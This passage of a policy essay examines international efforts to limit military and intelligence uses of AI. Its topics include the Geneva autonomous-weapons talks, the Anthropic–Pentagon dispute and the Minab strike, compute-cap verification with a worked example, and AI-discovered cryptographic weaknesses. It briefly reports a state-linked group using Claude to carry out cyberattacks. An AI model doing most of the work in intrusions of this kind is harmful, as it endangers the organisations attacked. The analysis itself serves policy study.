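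The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in February 2023 and revised that November, has the most practical detail of the declarations. The more than 50 states that have endorsed it agreed that senior officials should oversee the most consequential uses, that operators should learn not to trust a system too readily, and that militaries should test systems throughout their life and be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways. A military testing office could turn these measures into a checklist, which it could not easily do with the IDAIS statements.

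The measures are detailed largely because American officials based them on existing Pentagon policy. For the same reason, the declaration probably changed little in the United States, and its main effect would be on allies with no policy of their own. It is voluntary, no one inspects the results, and neither China nor Russia has endorsed it. The February 2023 version called for human control over nuclear weapons decisions, but the November version did not.

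### The Geneva talks on autonomous weapons

The longest-running official talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons. Its members have discussed lethal autonomous weapons for more than ten years. Diplomats lead the delegations, which often include officers and military lawyers. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* notes that the expert group on autonomous weapons was also meant to bring in legal, military and technological expertise. If a lack of military knowledge were the main obstacle, these talks should have gone better than most.

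The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on September 4, 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. The convention's members then met in Geneva from November 16 to decide what to do next. By midweek, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). Seven countries, among them Austria, Brazil and Mexico, wanted to negotiate one within a year. But all 128 members had to agree, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), which summarizes a Guardian report.

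*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the majority gave up its preferred wording in stages over the last two days. By Thursday evening, some delegations had proposed replacing "negotiate" with "consider and formulate", and "protocol", which would be binding, with "instrument", which might not be. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft on the screen still referred to negotiating an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By half past three, both had been removed, and the members agreed to "elaborate" an instrument instead. Løvold works for Lex International, a group that campaigns for a treaty, but the news agencies' accounts agree on the outcome.

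Delegates told one another that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. If so, nobody there could have changed Russia's position by explaining how autonomous weapons work. Delegates, even those who represent an army, can promise only what their government allows.

ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the members gave themselves until 2028. They did not decide whether the result would be legally binding. Still, the decision is slightly stronger than the expert group's earlier mandate, which was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" rather than an instrument (United Nations, 2025). Julien Thöni, the Swiss diplomat who chaired the conference, said the next two years should clarify which weapons existing law forbids and which ones states could regulate, according to The New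 Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026).

*States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026), a Reuters report published by Chronicle.lu, lists the United States and Israel alongside Russia as opponents of binding rules. According to the report, some observers and former military officials want states to consider a new process that does not need everyone's consent. Governments used such a process in 1997 to ban antipersonnel mines, in a treaty that the United States, Russia and China have never joined. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind the hundred or so countries that want one, but probably not the armies with the most advanced systems.

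### Did military participation produce stronger commitments?

| Forum | Part played by defense establishments | Result | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Hague summit, February 2023 | Dutch defense ministry helped organize | Nonbinding call to action | Endorsed | Endorsed |
| US-led political declaration, 2023 | Pentagon policy supplied much of the content | Nonbinding measures for armed forces | Led it | Did not endorse |
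| Seoul summit, September 2024 | South Korean defense ministry helped organize | Nonbinding plan | Endorsed | Did not endorse |
| A Coruña summit, February 2026 | Defense officials took part | Nonbinding declaration | Did not sign | Did not sign |
| Geneva review conference, November 2026 | Officers and military lawyers advised delegations | Two more years of talks | Opposed binding rules; joined consensus | Joined consensus |

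Military participation was associated with better coverage of weapons but not with stronger obligations. Every forum in the table dealt openly with weapons, and some of the texts contain measures that an officer could follow. However, the governments that discussed armies made only non-binding commitments, while European lawmakers wrote binding rules with penalties but exempted armies from them.

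This does not show that officers weaken agreements, because states are bound to be more reluctant to limit AI they may need in a war than AI that sorts job applications, whoever attends the meeting. The CCW itself produced a strong rule on a new weapon in 1995, when its members banned lasers designed to blind people permanently, before any army had used them widely. The United States, Russia and China all later accepted the ban, and the Pentagon had adopted its own policy against such lasers shortly before the vote. Commanders lost little from the ban because they had other ways to stop an enemy soldier, but few generals would say the same of limits on AI.

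### Reaching the military customer through the company

A civilian rule may still affect an army indirectly. Suppose a regulator requires a developer to train its model to refuse to help with nerve agents. If the developer offers only one version, an army that rents it gets the refusals too, even though the law exempts the army. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, a guide to a 2026 law that amended the AI Act, lists new enforcement powers for the EU's AI Office over such developers.

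The effect lasts only as long as the army and the public use the same product. A developer can build a separate version for the military, which the AI Act would exempt if the military were its only customer. An army can also download a model whose weights are public and remove the safeguards. Chinese developers cannot publicly refuse the PLA, so such limits would fall mainly on Western forces, and American officials could reasonably object to that.

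A company can also set its own limits by contract, and in early 2026 the Department of War and Anthropic disagreed over how far such limits can go. Anthropic had let the department use its AI model, Claude, on classified networks, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The department wanted to use the model for any lawful purpose. Its officials said they did not intend to use it for either purpose Anthropic had ruled out, but objected to a private company deciding what the military could do. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied in a public statement on February 26 that today's AI was not reliable enough to run fully autonomous weapons.

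The next day, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that the department would treat the company as a supply chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department. It said the contract ruled out using its models to direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. Critics answered that the department can rewrite its own policy. Anthropic sued, and in the spring the courts issued conflicting interim rulings.

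The two sides never agreed on what was at stake. Anthropic said that, as far as it knew, its two exceptions had not affected any government mission. The department held that a supplier should not be able to restrict lawful operations at all. The dispute shows that a company's limit can matter enough for a government to fight over it. It also suggests that such a limit is hard to maintain when the customer can punish the supplier and switch to a competitor.

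The war with Iran began on February 28, one day after Trump's order. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven, the Pentagon's AI-enabled targeting system, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. Maven, which Palantir builds, reportedly ran Claude at the time. One strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing US officials attribute the strike to outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and overreliance on AI, but the Pentagon had not released its findings by November 26. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

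The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used* (2026) reports that Amodei could not say what role, if any, Claude had played in the Minab strike, and that he said a human makes the final decision. If the head of the company does not know, a developer that sets conditions for a classified system may be unable to find out whether the customer keeps them. The indirect route of relying on developers' conditions therefore has the same verification problem as an agreement between states.

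Anthropic's limits would probably not have prevented the strike. They ruled out fully autonomous weapons, which do not include a targeting system whose suggestions a person approves. The important issue is how well that person can check a suggestion. A single team approving 1,000 targets in a day, one after another, would have less than a minute and a half for each, while twenty teams working in parallel would have almost half an hour. Planners may also have checked many of the targets weeks before the war. The total therefore does not show that anyone rushed, and only the armed forces know how many people reviewed each target and what information they could see.

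### Military cyber operations

The Geneva talks concern lethal weapons, so their result would hardly apply to a program that shuts down a power station. Most of the declarations' advice on targeting would hardly apply either. The most relevant existing promise dates from 2015 and does not mention AI. A group of UN government experts, including Americans, Russians and Chinese, agreed that a state should not knowingly damage another country's critical infrastructure through a cyber operation that breaks international law. The norm is voluntary and aimed mainly at peacetime, but the experts defined it by the damage rather than the tool, so it covers attacks by AI agents as well as by people. Participants in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue have proposed more specific limits on AI-enabled attacks.

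The indirect route has more promise in cyber operations than in conventional weapons, because commercial models are among the best tools for finding software flaws. A cyber unit that cannot use the leading models may fall behind, whereas a missile maker can manage without them. Developers already train models to refuse many requests for help with cyberattacks.

Those refusals are aimed at criminals, however, and the proposals for strengthening them allow for government access. The scientists who signed the IDAIS declaration in London wanted developers to give trusted defenders early access to dangerous models. Some of the best-qualified defenders work for organizations that also carry out attacks. US Cyber Command, for instance, protects the Pentagon's networks and conducts operations against foreign ones. If it receives a model three months before the public, it can repair flaws in American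 systems and exploit the same flaws in other countries' systems. Early access meant to protect the public could therefore give a military unit a head start on attacks, unless the developer or the government separated defensive and offensive work. The London signatories did not address this risk.

### The Trump–Xi understanding of November 2026

Presidents Trump and Xi may have personally agreed on a rule for military AI. On November 20, 2026, the day after they met in Shenzhen, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", according to a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne. "SI" is the administration's abbreviation for "super intelligence". Bessent also said that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being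 involved".

These sentences describe three different rules. Suppose a commander orders an air campaign and drones then choose their own targets for a week. A human launched the operation, so the campaign satisfies Bessent's last version, but it breaks the first, which requires a human to take part in every decision. A ship's defenses that automatically shoot down a missile would also break the first version, though few people would call that a major military action. "Involved" is also weaker than "in control", because it could describe someone who approves a list of targets without reading it.

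Bessent's account is also the only source for the agreement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) noted that no written statement released after the talks mentioned the agreement. According to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026), China said in its account that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", but did not mention military decisions. After the 2024 meeting in Lima, by contrast, both governments published almost the same sentence on nuclear weapons.

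The gap has possible innocent explanations. The presidents may have agreed on the idea and left the wording to their staffs, or Bessent may have turned a general remark by Xi into something more definite. Bessent repeated the point several times, so he did not misspeak, but he also presented it as one of the main achievements of the trip and had a reason to make it sound firm. As in the official AI talks, it was an economic official who explained a promise about armed forces, and no one from either defense establishment has publicly said what the promise requires.

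If the agreement exists, the presidents had the authority to make it. What it covers depends on which of Bessent's statements is closest to what the presidents said. There is no public evidence that anyone who runs a targeting staff or a cyber unit helped formulate it, and neither government has described a way to check compliance.

A published text would be the first sign of progress, and the two presidents could issue one when they meet at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. But if the text only repeats the principle, both militaries could comply without changing what they do, because existing policy in both countries already calls for human judgment or control over weapons.

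Better evidence would be an order from the Department of War or the Central Military Commission that newly specifies, for example, which operations count as major, how senior the person who approves them must be, or what that person must see first. Stronger evidence would be a weapons program that added an approval step or dropped an automatic mode because of the agreement. Outsiders are more likely to notice such a change in the United States, where Congress examines weapons budgets in public, than in China. The two militaries' crisis communications group could also produce evidence. If one side's drone fired on the other's ship, the delegates could ask who had approved the shot. An answer that named the responsible command, or admitted that nobody had approved the shot, would show that at least one military had begun to keep track of who approves such attacks.

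## AI in intelligence work: can secret uses be limited or checked?

A government knows when a drone has fired on one of its ships, but it may never find out that an intelligence agency has used AI to read its messages, and the agency will not admit it. Supporters of civilian talks see this as a reason not to try to limit spying, and to limit things that outsiders can see instead, such as large data centers. Those who want officials included can reply that the United States and China once agreed to limit one kind of spying, after talks that included intelligence officials.

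### What agencies use AI for

Intelligence agencies intercept far more calls and messages than their staff could hear or read. Software can transcribe and translate them, then rank them so that an analyst starts with the few that seem important. If the software ranks a crucial call too low, nobody listens to it or notices the mistake. Software also compares today's satellite picture of a missile base with last week's and marks the vehicles that have moved.

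In cyber espionage, an AI agent can search a network for flaws, break in and sort the stolen files. Anthropic reported in November 2025 that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about 30 organizations, with the model doing 80 to 90 percent of the work. The group got into a few of them.

AI can also help break codes. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how researchers used an AI model to seriously weaken HAWK, a digital signature method designed to withstand quantum computers. They also found a new attack on a simplified version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind. AES scrambles data in repeated rounds, and cryptographers attack versions with fewer rounds to gauge the full cipher's safety margin. Neither result affected systems in use. Agencies that break codes publish nothing comparable, so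 outsiders have to guess at the agencies' abilities from what companies report.

Governments restrict their own agencies' use of AI. In October 2024, the Biden administration told US agencies to warn readers when circulating intelligence analysis based solely on AI output. Inspectors and members of Congress with access to classified information can check whether agencies follow such a rule, but foreign governments cannot. A later president can also withdraw it.

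### Why governments rarely accept limits on spying

No treaty bans peacetime espionage in general. States punish the foreign spies they catch while sending out their own. A government that promised to stop would lose information, and it would need spies to find out whether its rival had stopped too. Even allies seldom make such promises. After reports in 2013 that the US National Security Agency (NSA) had monitored Chancellor Angela Merkel's phone, Germany sought a mutual no-spying agreement with the US but did not get one.

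A limit on AI in espionage would be harder to check than a limit on espionage itself. A company that discovers a theft can sometimes work out who took its files, but not whether a person or a program read them afterward. Officials can also argue that good intelligence prevents wars, because a government that can see its rival is not preparing an attack has less reason to strike first.

### The Obama–Xi cyber commitment of 2015

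In September 2015 the United States and China agreed on a narrow exception. Each government promised not to carry out or knowingly support the cyber theft of trade secrets and other business information "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (quoted in Conventus Law, 2015).

Whether a theft broke the promise therefore depended partly on its purpose. If Chinese hackers copied the design of an American jet engine, they would break the commitment if their government gave the design to a company that builds airliners, but not if the PLA used it for a fighter. The commitment also did not cover the theft of government records. Earlier that year, the United States had discovered that hackers had taken the personnel records of more than 21 million people. James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, expressed grudging respect for the operation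 and said American spies would have done the same if they could.

By its own account, the United States gave up little. Obama said in official remarks that the US government did not engage in economic espionage for commercial gain (Obama administration, 2015). Like the later promise on nuclear decisions, the commitment required Washington to affirm an existing policy.

The promise covers theft by AI agents because its wording does not depend on the hackers' tools. It might also cover theft of an AI model's weights, but only if the thief meant to help a company. An intelligence agency that stole the weights to build a better hacking tool for itself would not break the promise.

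Security officials did much of the preparation. Meng Jianzhu, who headed the Communist Party commission in charge of the police and courts, visited Washington from September 9 to 12 as Xi's special envoy. According to the Chinese account, *China, U.S. reach important consensus on cyber security* (2015), his delegation included officials from the Ministry of State Security and the police, justice and information technology ministries. The White House (2015) said the delegation met representatives of the FBI and the US intelligence community. American officials had also let it be known that they were preparing sanctions over the thefts.

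The Chinese account does not list the PLA, although the United States had charged five PLA officers in May 2014 with hacking American companies. If military officers had to be present for a rule to affect an army, the commitment should have had the least effect on the PLA.

### Whether China kept the commitment

In June 2016 the security company FireEye reported that break-ins by groups based in China had fallen by about 90 percent in two years. But the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. The American charges, the threat of sanctions and Xi's reorganization of the PLA could all have contributed. Some of the hackers may also have become better at hiding, which would have reduced the number of break-ins FireEye detected.

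American officials later concluded that China had broken its promise. Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said so publicly in November 2018, though he acknowledged that the number of attacks had dropped. The next month, the US Justice Department charged two hackers with stealing business secrets in association with the Ministry of State Security's bureau in Tianjin. Officials of that ministry had been in Meng's delegation. China denied the charges, and the two men never stood trial. If the charges are correct, taking part in the talks did not make the ministry keep China's promise.

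*U.S.-China Cyber Agreement*, by Rollins, Lawrence and colleagues, lists a promise by the United States and China to answer each other's requests for help with malicious cyber activity. A joint dialogue would meet twice a year to review how quickly and how well each side had answered, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Chinese President Xi’s September 2015 State Visit*. This review covered police cooperation and gave neither side a way to inspect the other's intelligence services.

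The dialogue met for the third time on December 7, 2016. The White House's *Statement by NSC Spokesperson Ned Price* (2016) records that the US attorney general and the secretary of homeland security co-chaired it with Guo Shengkun, China's minister of public security. The next day, National Security Advisor Susan Rice met Guo to stress the importance of "fully adhering" to the commitments.

Proving a violation is difficult even when the victim knows who broke in, because someone has to trace the stolen file to a company that profited from it. Often only intelligence agencies can do that, and they may let a theft go unpunished rather than reveal how they traced it.

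### Spies as inspectors in 1972

Intelligence agencies that resist limits on their own work also check whether other governments keep agreements. The United States and the Soviet Union wrote this role into two accords they signed in Moscow on May 26, 1972: a treaty restricting missile defenses and a five-year agreement freezing the number of launchers for long-range missiles on land and at sea.

Both texts relied on "national technical means", a euphemism for each state's own satellites, radars and listening stations. Each government promised not to interfere with the other's means or deliberately conceal anything in a way that would defeat them.

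The negotiators limited launchers because satellites could count missile silos, but not spare missiles in a warehouse or the warheads on each missile. Limiting what satellites could count made the agreement possible, but it also let the arms race shift to warheads, and both countries went on to put several on each missile.

Neither government openly discussed its spy satellites at the time. President Carter officially acknowledged the American ones only in 1978. The accords therefore show that rules can cover activities states do not admit to, although they protected satellite spying and did not restrict it.

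The satellites also detected a serious violation of the missile defense treaty, which allowed new early-warning radars only on the edges of each country, facing outward. In 1983 American satellites found one under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep inside Siberia. The United States could detect the radar without help, but the Soviet government insisted for years that it was for tracking objects in space, and did not admit until 1989, under different leadership, that it broke the treaty.

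Secrecy within a government can obstruct talks as much as secrecy between governments. *Cold Dawn*, John Newhouse's 1973 history of the SALT negotiations, describes a Soviet general, Nikolai Ogarkov, asking an American delegate not to discuss Soviet weapons in front of the Soviet delegation's civilians. The Americans knew things about Soviet forces that Soviet diplomats were not supposed to know. Chinese diplomats who negotiate on military AI today could be in the same position.

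### What outsiders can check about AI

Algorithms can't be photographed, so researchers have looked at the physical resources needed to build advanced AI, above all specialized chips, data centers and electricity. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) puts the power draw of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips at about 130 megawatts. Only about 500 data centers in the world had a capacity above 10 megawatts, few enough for an intelligence agency to watch.

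A government could hide a secret data center's electricity supply by powering it without the public grid. According to the same study, the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts. Chips also do about 1.6 times as much work per watt each year as the year before. If that continued for five years, the computing power that needed 130 megawatts would need only about 12.

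*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes several ways to find undeclared sites. Infrared images can reveal heat from chips, and suppliers' records can show who bought cooling systems and other special equipment. Inspectors could compare a building with its plans to rule out hidden rooms, as the International Atomic Energy Agency does at nuclear sites. Cameras could show whether anyone removed or tampered with the chips.

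These methods work best when the chips are in one place, but developers are getting better at splitting a training run among many smaller sites that are harder to notice. Whistleblowers and records that track every chip from factory to owner would still help. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including spies, leaks and official interviews, as highly feasible within a year. Human sources may also be the only way to learn what a secret site is for, so intelligence officers matter more to an AI agreement than they did to counting missile silos.

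### A worked example of an exempt site

Suppose two countries agree that nobody may use more than 10<sup>27</sup> operations (individual calculations) to train one AI model, but exempt military and intelligence sites. Assume that each chip can perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, about the speed of an H100, and that a training run uses 40 percent of that capacity. The time to reach the cap is then:

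Days = 10<sup>27</sup> ÷ (number of chips × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 × 86,400)

The last number is the seconds in a day. All these figures are assumptions for illustration. The power column uses 1.3 kilowatts per chip, based on the estimate of 130 megawatts for 100,000 chips.

| Chips at the site | Approximate power | Days to reach the cap |
|---|---|---|
| 15,400 | 20 megawatts | 1,880 |
| 50,000 | 65 megawatts | 579 |
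| 200,000 | 260 megawatts | 145 |

In a hypothetical country, a commercial data center has 50,000 chips and the intelligence agency's exempt site has 200,000. Inspectors visit the commercial site and confirm that no training run there could have reached the agreement's cap within a year. The agency's site could have passed the cap in less than five months without breaking the agreement.

The rival's analysts can use satellite images of the agency's building to estimate its power use and calculate the earliest date the site could have passed the cap. They cannot tell whether the chips are training a new model or running an old one on intercepted phone calls, because both produce heat. After 145 days, cautious analysts will assume the site has trained a model past the cap, and may advise their own government to start a secret training run. An exemption meant to protect secrets could therefore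 intensify the competition.

The two governments could instead limit the electricity that an exempt site may use. At 20 megawatts, one site would need more than five years to reach the cap, and the rival government could check the limit from outside. But several exempt sites could work together, and better chips would shorten the time needed. If chips improved 1.6-fold a year, a site with new chips three years later could reach the cap in about 460 days on the same power.

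The agencies would have to accept less computing power for their ordinary work, and only they could say how much they need. Guest and Williams observe that arms control agreements seem easier to make when countries are able and willing to share information about the weapons, but intelligence agencies are seldom willing to share such information. A training cap would also not limit how an agency uses a finished model, since running one to sort intercepts or look for software flaws takes far fewer operations than training it.

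### The cryptography findings of December 2026

Governments once had many of the best codes and code-breaking methods to themselves. Staff at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, invented public-key encryption in the early 1970s, and the agency kept it secret until 1997, long after academics had discovered it independently. In 2026 companies made important discoveries first and took them to a government.

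On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of the discoveries. They also said the findings do not affect the newer US post-quantum standards and are not an immediate threat to the public.

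Three days earlier, the NSA had issued a warning urging operators of the most sensitive American networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to quantum-resistant encryption, according to Matishak and Martin (2026), in *Feds*. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid, and expected any exploitation to remain "the domain of national security", according to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*.

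The NSA, like US Cyber Command, has both a defensive and an offensive role. It protects American secrets and breaks foreign codes. The companies plan to replace their vulnerable systems by mid-2027, but US agencies have until 2035, with earlier deadlines for the most important systems. Until other governments and companies have switched too, anyone who knows the weaknesses may be able to exploit them. There is no public evidence that the NSA has exploited them, but outsiders would be unlikely to see any even if it had.

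Switching also cannot protect messages that someone has already copied. The NSA warned that adversaries are collecting encrypted information now, hoping to read it later, and American agencies are presumably doing the same.

The companies had good reasons to go to the government first. Publishing the methods would have helped criminals and foreign agencies before anyone could repair the affected systems. The government also publicly acknowledged the problem, and its public advice is as useful to a bank in Shanghai as to one in New York. But the companies and officials decided together how much the rest of the world would learn.

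Five days earlier, Anthropic had published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography, a basis for some of the new standards, after showing the work to outside cryptographers and the US government. Experts could then debate how serious the attack was, which they cannot do for the weaknesses the companies are withholding.

Any American advantage may be short-lived. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI models help find encryption flaws as global security fears mount* (2026) describes a November 30 report by researchers at universities in Finland and China, who credited Chinese models with helping to find 63 flaws, 25 of them critical, in technologies meant to protect data against future computers. China also has a stronger legal claim on some discoveries, because its rules have since 2021 required makers of network products to report security flaws in them to the industry ministry within two days. An international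 rule requiring developers to warn "the authorities" about dangerous findings would therefore send some of those findings to intelligence services in both countries.

### Does the intelligence director's office join the talks with China?

In October 2026, President Trump chose Jay Clayton, who heads the US intelligence community as director of national intelligence, to lead the government's AI task force, the "Super Intelligence Force". The task force was to consult consumers, religious organizations, infrastructure providers and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes its focus as using existing law to make AI companies behave responsibly. These are domestic tasks, and Clayton is a lawyer and former head of the US financial markets regulator, not a career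 intelligence officer.

Clayton also spoke for the government when the companies disclosed their cryptography findings. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) reports that the White House circulated the companies' statement with one from Clayton, who called cooperation with them essential to national security.

It is not publicly known whether Clayton's office takes part in the official AI talks with China, where Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has led the American side. Public accounts of the talks name nobody from that office, but they do not list every delegate. In 2015, by contrast, the White House said publicly that intelligence representatives had met Xi's envoy.

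One obvious reason to keep American intelligence officials in the background is that their presence would give Chinese delegates even more reason to say little. Former US officials told Chow that talks on AI safety already give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities (*Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026).

But some incidents would be hard to handle without Clayton's office. If an American company found a flaw in encryption that banks in both countries use, officials would have to decide whether to alert Beijing through the new incident channel. A warning could protect the banks and reassure China that the United States was not exploiting the flaw. It could also help Chinese hackers attack systems that Americans had not yet repaired, and deprive American agencies of a source of intelligence. Bessent could deliver the warning,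 but he would need the agencies to explain what it might reveal. Neither the companies' joint statement nor the press reports on the December findings mention any warning to Beijing.
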